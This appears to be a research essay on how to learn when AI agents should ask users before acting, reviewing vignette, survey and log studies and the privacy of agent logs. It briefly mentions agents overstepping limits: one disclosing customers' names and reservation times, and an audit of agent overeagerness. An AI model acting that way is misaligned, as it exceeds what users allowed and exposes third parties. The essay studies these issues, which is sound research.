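Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the hard pairs, or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two choices from easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout, so most people presumably chose the same way and the choice revealed little about them. Similarly, a developer would learn almost nothing by asking whether the agent should check before deleting an old installer, and would learn more by asking about a file that the principal might or might not want to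 keep.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people left things out. Ellis and Huang had a model write instructions from each participant's 13 choices, and an agent that used these was right 73% of the time. The model's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Relying on instructions also reduced accuracy more for people whose choices were harder to describe. For example, a person may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Expected utility theory rules out this reversal because both chances have been divided by four. Each additional inconsistency of this kind was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for past choices.

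Instructions still worked better for 28% of participants, past choices worked better for 46%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants had to choose which agent should decide for them. Among those for whom one agent worked better, 56% picked it, which isn't statistically distinguishable from chance. Letting users choose between writing rules and having an agent learn from their behaviour may therefore not give each user the method that suits them.

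The results may not carry over fully to escalation. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which favours predictions based on past choices. But a written rule such as "never touch anything belonging to a client" can cover a folder unlike any the agent has handled. Participants also saw the exact odds and prizes, while the owner of a video has no such information.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found a similar gap between what people say they want in general and their answers about specific cases. They had GPT-5 generate 16 scenarios in which a project manager receives an email. The scenarios covered every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether it was hard to answer, whether the sender was more or less important, and whether the request was routine or novel. Each of 50 participants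 saw 15 pairs of emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have AI draft a reply to. Participants then ranked the four features by how much each had mattered.

Urgency came first in the ranking but had no correlation with how often people chose an email. The effort of writing the reply had a correlation of 0.597. Lai and colleagues turned each set of results into weights and used them to predict the comparisons:

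| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and behaviour, but their participants chose between vignettes and had no real email to answer. The study shows that people are poor at describing their own answers to vignettes, but it can't show whether those answers match what they would do at work.

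The gap is also smaller than it looks. Urgency's average rank was 2.06 and effort's was 2.18, so participants rated them almost equally, yet the researchers gave urgency a third more weight. The weights based on choices were apparently tested on the same comparisons they came from, which gave them an advantage. A model that the researchers tested on new comparisons was right 60.5% of the time, still slightly better than the participants' rankings. A correlation of zero doesn't prove that urgency is irrelevant. Participants were keener on AI help with urgent routine emails than with urgent novel ones. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, urgency could make people want more help with some emails and less with others, with the two effects canceling out on average.

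In both studies, asking people about particular cases did better than asking them for a general rule, by three or four percentage points. Neither study tested whether people's answers about a described case predict what they choose when the choice has consequences. The best evidence on that question comes from other fields.

### Votes on real people

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's origin, age, education and other attributes, then voted in secret. The process was much like a vignette study with real consequences. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared the referendum results with survey answers. In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities about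 invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes. To match the original voters, they analysed only people who were at least 30 and said they had taken part in such referendums.

In the real votes, country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15–19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers tested five survey designs to see which would recover the 21 effects found in the votes, including those of origin. They also tried one of the designs on students and staff of a university in Zurich.

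| Survey design | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants, in text | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant, in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant, in text | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| Two applicants, must choose one | 4 points | 21 points | not possible |
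| The same, with the university sample | 7 points | 28 points | not possible |

The best design, which showed two applicants side by side and let respondents accept or reject each, reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. A single applicant described in a paragraph looked the most like the real leaflet, but under that design the penalty was too small to detect. Respondents probably paid less attention when they saw one applicant at a time. More of them accepted everyone, which pulls every measured effect towards zero, and people who saw pairs spent about 60% longer on the task. A vignette about one deletion, with "go ahead" and "ask me first" as the options, has the same weakness as the single-applicant design.

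The average errors make all the designs look more accurate than they were, because most of the 21 true effects were small. The single-paragraph design had an average error of only four points even though it missed the effect that dominated the real votes. A study of escalation could likewise report a small average error while missing the effect of permanent deletion.

Even the best design predicted that voters would reject only about 21% of the actual applicants, when they rejected 37%. The votes and the survey were more than a decade apart, though other polls suggest that attitudes to immigration were fairly stable over that time. In the university sample, even the ranking of the features was wrong, with no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a sizeable one for Germans. *DelegationBench*, with its three computer-science students, faces the same risk.

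### Job applications to the same employers

The Swiss study couldn't match individual voters with individual respondents, but Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tested the same employers twice. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to real German apprenticeship vacancies and recorded the replies. Eight weeks later, they surveyed the same employers, asking them to judge eight invented applicants whose cover letters, CVs and school certificates closely resembled the originals. The employers didn't know about the earlier test, and 480 completed the survey.

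The results are almost the reverse of the Swiss ones. Employers invited similar shares of applicants in the field (54%) and in the survey (59%), but the applicants' features had different effects in each. A Turkish name reduced the chance of a real invitation by seven percentage points and made no difference in the survey. Compared with applicants who had never enrolled in college, those who had dropped out did five percentage points worse in the survey and slightly better in the field, although the field difference could be due to chance.

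Employers hiding their prejudice from the researchers doesn't explain the result for college dropouts, which is hardly a sensitive subject. The survey matched the field results no better among employers who scored low on a measure of giving socially desirable answers, or among those who took longer over each applicant. Limiting the field results to the employers who later completed the survey didn't improve the match either.

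The similar overall rates may be partly luck. The survey included applicants with weaker school certificates, whom employers invited less often, but the field test did not. If both had used the same applicants, the rates would probably have been further apart.

Forster and Neugebauer speculate that vignettes might predict smaller decisions, such as whether to forward an email, better than decisions about job interviews, which take up a firm's time and money. Answering an agent's question also takes little time, which gives some reason to hope that vignettes can predict the answers, although a deletion that follows from an answer may have larger consequences.

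### Doctors, software updates and browser warnings

In medicine, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) tested vignettes against both real behaviour and the written record of it. Trained actors visited 20 physicians unannounced, each pretending to have one of several common conditions, and reported what the physician did. The researchers also scored the medical charts from those visits and the same physicians' answers to vignettes that matched the actors' cases. Each method produced 160 scores, eight per physician. The physicians met 76.2% of the criteria for good care according to the actors' reports, 71.0% according to the vignettes and 65.6% according to the charts.

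The vignettes therefore came closer than the record of what had happened, presumably because physicians do things that they don't write down. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004) reported the same ordering in a follow-up with 116 physicians. A log can thus be less accurate than an answer about an imaginary case.

However, the medical studies tested whether physicians know and do the right thing, for which there are national guidelines. There are no guidelines for whether a particular person wants to hear about a particular file. Similar average scores also don't prove that the vignettes and the actors revealed the same omissions, and an agent needs to be right about individual cases.

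People who answer questions about computer security face temptations more like those of an agent's user. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, showed 2,092 survey respondents one of 11 real software update messages and compared their answers with 517,932 records of when computers had installed those updates. Respondents who answered for themselves said they would update within a week, but most computers took a few weeks. Another group, asked what they would recommend to a friend, advised updating immediately.

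That last result matters for labels from strangers. Someone judging another person's agent is in a similar position to someone advising a friend, and may describe what a careful user ought to want. An agent that followed such labels could ask more questions than its user would welcome.

The survey identified some influences better than others. In both the survey and the records, people who usually updated quickly were also quicker to install the update in question, though the survey exaggerated the link. But there was no consistent relationship for details of the message, such as its length or whether it mentioned a restart. Respondents may not have read the messages carefully, or may not know which details affect them.

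The two sets of data came from different people and were at least five years apart. In another example of selective labelling, the records included only computers that eventually installed the update, so Redmiles and colleagues had to exclude respondents who said they never would. The comparison therefore covers how quickly people update but not whether they do.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million browser warnings about websites in Firefox and Chrome. Many of the warnings were about a site whose identity the browser couldn't verify. Users continued past this kind of warning 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. In an earlier survey of 409 people about similar warnings, fewer than half said they would continue. Laboratory studies of older but similar Firefox warnings had found rates of 55% to 80%. In one of those studies,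 more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

The survey may have been a better guide than laboratory observation for Firefox, but it was badly wrong for Chrome. These studies used different people and different versions of the warnings, so comparing them is less exact than the Swiss or German comparisons. Still, the difference between the two browsers is striking in itself, because both groups of users were making real decisions about the same sort of risk.

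Part of the explanation is that Firefox by default remembered that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned them again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. This person continues past one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), though their wishes and actions are the same. An agent that remembers approvals will likewise produce a lower approval rate than one that keeps asking, so even a rate from real use may not apply to an agent with a different design.

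### Rankings, rates and the missing test

Vignette answers matched the ranking of features in real choices most closely in the Swiss study, where conditions were unusually favourable. The respondents had made the same kind of decision before, the leaflets had stated the relevant facts in a few words, and the side-by-side comparison kept people attentive. The German employers were also experienced and saw nearly the same documents both times, but their answers matched less closely, so these conditions make a close match more likely but do not guarantee it.

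The results for update messages suggest that vignettes do worst with details that a person could easily overlook. If the same is true for agents, vignettes should be fairly reliable about features that a real prompt displays prominently, such as the word "delete", but less reliable about features that the principal would have to notice or work out, such as the fact that a client can also see the folder.

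Overall rates are less dependable. The Swiss respondents were more generous than the voters, the survey respondents were more diligent about updates than real users, and phone users were more protective of their data when refusing had no consequences for them. In each case, the advance answer was closer to what a conscientious person would say. For AI agents, that answer is presumably "ask me first". If the pattern holds, people's answers to vignettes will overstate how many questions they want, but nobody has tested this.

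An agent could therefore use vignettes, with some caution, to decide that permanently deleting a file deserves a question more than moving it to the Trash does. Vignettes are a poor basis for deciding how many questions to ask in a day.

None of these studies compares what people said in advance they wanted an agent to raise with what the same people wanted when the issue came up during their own agent's work. The simulated day came closest, but its files and money were imaginary, and its prompts recorded whether people approved an action, not whether they were glad to be asked. The smartphone studies used real apps and data, but they too measured approval.

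For a direct test, researchers would recruit people who already use an agent on their own files. Participants would first write rules and answer vignettes about the kinds of action the agent takes. Over the following weeks, the agent would choose at random whether to raise a matter or settle it silently. It would settle a matter silently only if the person could undo the action. Soon after each case, the person would say whether they had wanted the matter raised. The researchers could then check whether the advance answers predicted how often people wanted matters raised, how each feature of a case affected that, and which individual matters they wanted raised.

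Interpreting agreement on individual labels would require two benchmarks. The first is the agreement expected by chance. If people answer "ask" 80% of the time on both occasions, unrelated answers would still agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so 75% agreement would be unimpressive. The second is how consistently people answer the same vignette twice. If they repeat their own answer only 80% of the time, 75% would be close to the best any method could achieve. The 75% figure from the simulated day was reported without either benchmark.

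Some participants should also skip the advance questions altogether, because answering them could change what people want when the agent later asks.

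## Whether asking creates the preference it records

A principal who has never thought about old videos can still answer an advance question about one by working out a view on the spot from whatever the question mentions. Researchers call the result a constructed preference, and a different wording might have produced a different one. The question may also change what the principal does afterwards. Someone who reads a vignette about a client's video may start checking the Downloads folder, even if their answer accurately reported what they already wanted.

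### Constructed and discovered preferences

The classic evidence that questions shape answers comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
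| Bigger prize | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should want more money for it. But after choosing the safer bet, students put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize 83% of the time, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. After choosing the bet with the bigger prize, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. Students who contradicted themselves had reported preferences just as strong as those of the other students, so indifference doesn't explain the contradictions.

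Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, so the size of the prize influences the price most. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds. The decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed a similar but broader theory in which people put a preference together by whatever method suits the task and the effort they are willing to make.

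Questions about escalation could produce the same kind of contradiction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the principal would object to losing a $20 file and a 5% chance that they would object to losing a $200 video. The expected loss is $10 in both cases. If a researcher asks whether the agent should raise the file or the video, the principal may pick the file because they are more likely to want to keep it. If the researcher asks how many dollars it would be worth to have the agent ask about each one, the principal may start from $20 and $200 and put a higher price on being asked about the video.

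Loomes and Pogrebna recount that David Grether and Charles Plott brought these reversals to economists' attention in 1979. Plott later proposed a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis, under which people have stable preferences but give inconsistent answers until practice, incentives and feedback help them find out what those preferences are.

A principal's answers may become more stable with repetition whether they are discovering a preference or constructing one. If they are discovering it, their yes-or-no answers, rankings and prices should converge as they experience lost files and needless interruptions, whereas if they are constructing it, different kinds of question may keep producing different stable answers.

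Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment comes close to testing whether asking people for a preference creates it. Fourteen students played for real money and made each choice three times. Before the third, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier choices and asked for a careful final decision. They set their prices in the same way. Even so, in 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, while pricing the other bet at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices. If he had only been asked to choose, or only to set prices, his preference would have looked settled, because he favored the same bet all three times.

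Plott could reply that the students didn't play these bets until they had made every decision, so they couldn't learn from the results. Feedback is also scarce in escalation, and it is lopsided. A needless question bothers a principal immediately, but if each silent deletion has a 5% chance of causing a loss, there is a 36% chance that 20 deletions will cause none. People may therefore learn from practice that questions are annoying well before they learn that deletions are risky.

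### How often people repeat an answer

People can also change their answer when the question stays the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports studies that asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger study analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, among dozens of other pairs, and the researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to spot.

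Stability here means the share of the time that a person made their own more common choice, so the minimum is 50%. It averaged at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% for three controversial pairs. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

A single label is less reliable than the 86% figure suggests. A person who picks one patient 86% of the time would give the same answer on two random occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The average for the controversial pairs is higher, around 80%, because some people hardly wavered and others changed often. If labels for contested escalations behave similarly, about one in five would change if the researcher asked again.

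Carelessness doesn't seem to be why people's answers varied. They took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time when the software offered them the chance. Their choices varied more when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority.

This pattern would be fairly reassuring for escalation, because mistakes on close calls cost little. If the expected loss from staying silent is $4.50 and a question costs $4, an agent that wrongly stays silent costs its principal only 50 cents. Unstable labels would do much more harm if they were common for valuable files that the principal would probably miss.

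Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched on about 80% of pairs, while those from models of different people matched on 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from the modeling itself, since predictions from models trained on an imaginary person who always followed the same rules matched only 89% of the time. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which probably made them more reliable. Even so, an agent that learns from a single session is likely to pick up some random variation in that session's answers.

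### When a question changes later behaviour

Much of the early evidence that questions change behaviour comes from marketing. Morwitz et al. (1993) studied more than 40,000 Americans in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* and found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a car raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people with experience of the product.

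Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004) investigated why in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*. They gave students information about five unfamiliar Canadian candy bars and later let them choose one. Asking students how likely they were to try a Canadian candy bar, without naming a brand, made them more likely to choose bars they already liked and less likely to choose bars they disliked, as long as those attitudes came easily to mind. If questions about agents work this way, they would make a nervous principal more cautious and a relaxed one more permissive, and an average across both could show no change.

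Questions may also make people's later choices fit their answers. Researchers writing for the marketing site MarketingProfs summarise three studies of people buying groceries, cars and computers. The correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was 58% greater among consumers who had taken a survey than among similar consumers who hadn't. A study that compares vignette answers with the same people's later choices could therefore overstate how well vignettes predict the choices of people who never answered any.

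A survey can change behaviour even when it doesn't ask about intentions. Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates*, ran five field studies in which they randomly chose whom to survey, then measured behaviour without relying on people's own reports. Surveys increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance in three health studies, but had no detectable effect on borrowing in two microlending studies. According to the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, surveyed households in one of the insurance studies were 25% more likely to take up insurance, even if the offer came several months later. At most six of the survey's hundreds of questions were about insurance. Zwane and colleagues suggest limited attention could explain the pattern,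 since a survey may remind people of things they have neglected.

Treurniet (2021), in *The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology*, found something similar among 2,572 Kenyan farmers. The researchers could afford to interview only some of them, so they chose at random whom to approach. At most nine of up to 158 questions were about aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on maize. Soon afterwards, the project sold a product that protects maize from aflatoxin and recorded who bought it. Not everyone selected took part, and those who did might differ from the rest, so Treurniet compared the farmers who were selected with those who weren't, then scaled up the difference to allow for missed interviews. Being interviewed raised the share who bought the product by 9.2 percentage points.

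The interviews may have interfered with another experiment on the same farmers. Farmers who had not been interviewed bought more of the product when they were offered a higher price for safe maize, but the offer had little effect on those who had been interviewed. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a developer who tests a new deletion warning only on people who have answered vignettes about deletion could wrongly conclude that the warning is useless.

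Individual results like these need some caution because of publication bias: studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that don't. Reviews of what researchers call the question-behaviour effect measure it in standard deviations, where 0 means no effect and 0.2 is conventionally small. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour and among students. They found little support for any of the main explanations, including the one that Morwitz and Fitzsimons favour.

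Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, included only randomised trials and found a much smaller effect:

| Trials included | Number of trials | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 22 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| No preregistered protocol | 37 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
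| Preregistered protocol | 6 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

A preregistered protocol is a plan that researchers record before they have results, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing one. The lack of an effect in those six trials casts doubt on the effect, and a statistical test of all 43 trials also pointed to publication bias. But the questions in the six trials covered different things and the results varied a lot, so they don't prove that asking never has an effect. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent.

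An average question about an agent probably has a very small effect or none. The exceptions may be questions about things people rarely think of until something goes wrong, such as backups and shared folders, which are more like insurance than borrowing in this respect.

### Helping to design an agent

Researchers can go beyond a survey by having people help to build an agent from their answers. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 UK residents to build agents meant to answer questions about home energy as the residents would. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview, the person corrected the description, answered three test scenarios and saw the agent's answers to them. If the two sets of answers differed too much, Fell revised the description and repeated the test. Afterwards, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that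 their agent represented their preferences well.

The agents' answers to new scenarios were less impressive. Some agents took the same side as their owner every time, while at least one almost never did. The agents always took a side, even though people were sometimes neutral on a proposal. When an agent and its owner took opposite sides on slowing electric-car charging when renewable power was low, the agent was always the one in favour. Participants couldn't have noticed this pattern because each saw only their own agent.

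Some of the agreement during the interviews came from participants shifting their views towards their agent's. One participant opposed automated control of appliances, read the agent's response and decided that their real objection was to control by a third party. Another participant opposed special energy tariffs for struggling households, so Fell's process added that view to the agent's description. The agent then opposed a later proposal involving such tariffs, but by then the participant was neutral. The description still contained an opinion that the participant had held only briefly, or had never held very firmly.

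Fell argues that participation can lead people to trust an agent more than it deserves. The study can't show that this happened, because it had no comparison group and only 12 participants, most of whom liked the idea of such an agent from the start. But the possibility matters for escalation, because a principal who has spent an hour helping to write an agent's rules may supervise it less closely, and so interrupt it less, even if the rules are poor.

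### Effects on vignettes, prompts and logs

Vignettes draw attention to the features they list, and people may keep noticing those features after the study ends. Someone who has never wondered who else can see a folder may well start to wonder after reading eight vignettes about shared folders. Randomizing the order of the vignettes lets the researcher measure part of this effect without extra work. If people are keener for the agent to ask about a particular file after reading a vignette that mentions a client, that vignette has influenced their answer.

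In-the-moment prompts have more opportunities to influence people, because they come repeatedly and concern real files. If a researcher asks about every deletion but asks about only one in every 20 moves to the Trash, the principal may conclude that deletions are what to worry about. Repetition can also have the opposite effect through approval fatigue, or push people further in the direction they already leaned, as in Morwitz et al.'s study.

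Logs of real tasks avoid the influence of a researcher's questions, but the product's own permission requests may also shape what users want. A Claude Code user who sees hundreds of permission requests for commands but none for reading files may come to think of commands as the risky part of the work and never form a view about what the agent reads. The log will then contain few objections to reading, which a developer could mistake for evidence that users like the default. The developer could measure the default's influence by randomly assigning new users different defaults, moving everyone to the same settings after a month, and comparing what they object to from then on.

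### Preferences formed on reflection

A defender of constructed preferences could say that they are often better than what came before. If a vignette makes the principal realise that a client can see the folder, the principal's new wish is better informed than their old indifference. The Kenyan farmers may have been wise to buy protection against a poison after an interview reminded them of it. On this view, researchers should encourage people to think carefully and should use their considered answers as labels.

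This is persuasive when the question reveals a fact that the principal overlooked, but less so when reflection only reinforces the question's emphasis. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 14 students thought carefully about both their choices and their prices, and many still contradicted themselves. Fell's participants reflected with an agent's answer in front of them, and four described an agent's response as "better" than their own. An agent with different leanings might have persuaded them of something else.

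Researchers can test whether reflection improves a preference by first asking different people different kinds of question about the same files. Later, they would show each person any conflicting answers, explain what each choice would involve, and ask them to resolve the conflict. For example, "ask me before every deletion" would have meant 40 questions last week. If people reach similar conclusions whichever questions they started with, and still hold them during real work a few weeks later, their considered answers are a better target than their first ones. If their conclusions still depend on the first questions, reflection has made them more confident without making the recorded preference more trustworthy.

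### A randomised test

A researcher could more easily test whether vignettes change how people supervise an agent. They could recruit new users and have a random half answer vignettes about deletions, messages and purchases before they start using the agent. The other half would answer an equally long survey about something unrelated, so that both groups know they are in a study. The researcher would then use the logs to compare how often each group interrupts the agent.

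Suppose the group without vignettes interrupts in 6% of turns, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9% in the other group, at the usual 5% significance level. If every turn were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.91] / (0.09 − 0.06)² ≈ 1,200 turns.

Turns by the same person are not independent, because some people interrupt far more than others. If each person contributes m turns, the researcher must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one person's turns are, from 0 (no more alike than turns by different people) to 1 (identical).

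| ρ | Turns per person | Turns per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | about 2,350 | 118 |
| 0.05 | 100 | about 7,170 | 72 |
| 0.20 | 20 | about 5,780 | 290 |
| 0.20 | 100 | about 25,060 | 251 |

Both values of ρ are invented, so the researcher would need a pilot study to estimate the real value. Longer logs are a poor substitute for more people, because if ρ is 0.20, each group needs at least 241 people no matter how many turns each person contributes.

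The target of 9% is also optimistic. By a standard conversion, a rise from 6% to 9% corresponds to an effect size of about 0.24, the average that Wood and colleagues found. The effect size of 0.06 in Miles and colleagues' review would raise the rate only to about 6.6%, and detecting it would take around 22,000 independent turns per group. A study designed to detect the larger effect could therefore miss a small influence of vignettes.

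Counting only interruptions could also mislead. Vignettes that make people more cautious might lead them to approve actions by hand, and they would then refuse more actions but interrupt less. The researcher should also record permission settings and refusals, and compare the groups' spread as well as their averages, since some people may become more cautious and others less. Some participants will skip the vignettes, so the main comparison should be between the groups as randomly assigned, as Treurniet's was. Preregistering all of this would guard against reporting only the measure that happened to change.

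At the end, both groups should answer the same vignettes in random order. If the groups' answers differ, the early vignettes have changed what people say they want, even if the logs show no change in what they do. Repeating a few questions days later, with the answer options in a different order, would show how much people's answers vary anyway.

The vignettes should also offer a "no view" option. Without it, someone who has never thought about the matter must invent a preference or choose "ask me first" as the safe answer, which may partly explain why "ask" is so common. A person who wants to decide about each client file is different from one who has no opinion about client files yet. The agent might ask both about the first file, but only the person who wants to decide each time has said they want to be asked again.

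## Cost, rare events and privacy

The cost of each label limits how many people a researcher can question. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, the researchers invited 120 people and paid $25 to each of the 73 who finished evaluating five scenarios. That is $1,825 for 365 evaluations, or $5 each.

The median participant took 42 minutes, or about eight minutes per scenario, partly because participants also rated how serious each failure was and described how they would respond. A question with only "go ahead" and "ask me first" as answers would be quicker and probably cheaper. But the $5 doesn't include the time the researchers spent screening applicants and checking scenarios that a model had drafted.

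An in-the-moment prompt takes the principal's attention. If the $4 assumed in the Downloads example is about right, a prompt costs nearly as much as a scenario evaluation, but far fewer prompts are available. The 2017 smartphone study got only about one answer per person per day.

Reviewing a log takes time mainly because someone has to read it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) labelled a public collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions. For each kind of label, two of the researchers used ten examples to agree on definitions, labelled another 90 separately, and then discussed every disagreement. A set of 100 reference labels therefore took about 200 individual judgments, plus the discussions.

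The researchers used models to label the rest. The two humans had agreed 94% of the time on whether a user's message pushed back against the agent's work. GPT-5.4 matched the reference labels 83% of the time, and a small open-weight model matched them 79% of the time. The researchers chose the small model because each judgment required the whole session up to that point, which made GPT-5.4 expensive to use. Human reviewers also have to read that context.

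In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts but interrupted only 4.5% of turns, so their messages contain far more evidence of dissatisfaction than their interruptions do. But much of this pushback is about code that doesn't work, and reporting a bug doesn't show that the user wishes the agent had asked first.

### Finding rare events

A low price per label doesn't help much if nearly all the labels are for routine actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a kind of case occurs at rate r, finding n of them takes on average

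n / r randomly chosen actions.

If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a researcher would need to sample 100/0.008 = 12,500 actions to find 100 irreversible ones on average. To be 95% sure of finding at least 100, the researcher would need about 14,600.

| Source of labels | Price per label | 100 irreversible actions, sampling at random | The same, if software finds them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | $5 | $500 | $500 |
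| In-the-moment prompts | $4 (assumed) | $50,000 | $400 |
| Log review by two people | $10 (assumed) | $125,000 | $1,000 |

The price for log review assumes that each person spends five minutes on an action and earns $60 an hour. Vignettes avoid the extra cost of random sampling because the researcher can write 100 cases about irreversible actions. Prompts would also be slow, because 100 participants giving one answer each per day would need 125 days.

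These figures are too low if the researcher needs 100 irreversible actions that the principal *wanted* raised. If people want to hear about one in five of these actions, finding 100 that they want raised would mean searching through 62,500 actions. The 0.8% also comes from a particular mix of work. Almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and sampling by tool call gives more weight to tasks with many small steps. An agent that answers a company's email will probably take irreversible actions much more often.

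Vignettes avoid the search, but only records of real use can show how often irreversible actions occur.

### Targeted sampling

The last column of the table shows that most of the money goes to searching for irreversible actions. Suppose a filter for actions that delete, send or pay for something flags 500 of the 12,500 actions, including 80 of the 100 irreversible ones. Asking about all 500 would cost $2,000, or $25 for each irreversible action found, compared with $500 under random sampling.

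An estimate based on the resulting labels would put the share of irreversible actions at 16%. Weighting the answers can correct for this, as in experience sampling, but not for the 20 irreversible actions that the filter missed, because those could never be selected. The missed actions may also be the ones that matter most, such as a deletion buried in a setup script, which the principal would probably overlook too.

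Like random sampling, checking the filter requires many labels because irreversible actions are rare. One in every 600 of the 12,000 unflagged actions is irreversible. If the researcher labels 500 of them at random, there is a 43% chance of finding no irreversible actions, and the filter will appear to have missed nothing.

Some researchers select for variety instead. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) builds tests of agents from the openings of SWE-chat sessions. A random sample of 100 filtered sessions would have included about 31 from a single repository, the store of files for one software project. The researchers therefore took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, which gave them 100 sessions from 41 repositories.

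This makes the tests more varied, but they no longer show how common anything is in the original collection. The researchers had also removed sessions already labelled as containing agent misbehaviour, which is sensible for a test that should begin with a clean record but would invalidate an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

### What a log exposes

A researcher who records 12,500 actions to find 100 irreversible ones also collects 12,400 records they don't need. These can include private messages, passwords, medical letters and an employer's unreleased plans. Even a log of the Downloads task would list every file name in the folder.

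Many of the people who appear in records of real tasks never agreed to be in them. One Reddit user in *Babysitting AI Agents* complained that an agent had disclosed customers' names and reservation times. The log of that session would contain the same details. The user could agree to share their own messages with a researcher but couldn't consent on the customers' behalf.

Coding logs are especially easy to expose because developers often store their work in public. The SWE-chat sessions come from a logging tool made by the company Entire. According to Entire's documentation, the tool saves transcripts in the project's own repository, so they are public if the repository is. It uploads them by default and tries to remove passwords and access keys, but it removes personal data such as email addresses only if the developer turns that on. It never scans images, so a screenshot of a customer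 database would be uploaded unredacted. The company advises users not to treat redaction as a guarantee.

### How SWE-chat obtained its logs

Baumann and colleagues searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for public repositories whose developers had turned on Entire's logging. They kept those with licences that allow redistribution and did not collect images attached to prompts. They then used software to remove names, email addresses, phone numbers and credentials. Stanford University's ethics board judged the study exempt from full review.

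Developers opted into Entire's logging, which helps them trace how their code came about. The researchers say that developers explicitly opted in, but the paper describes no separate request to join a research dataset. Because uploading is now the default, someone who turns on logging in a public repository can publish their conversations without making a second decision. Some developers surely understood and welcomed this, but turning on logging is weaker consent than agreeing to take part in a named study.

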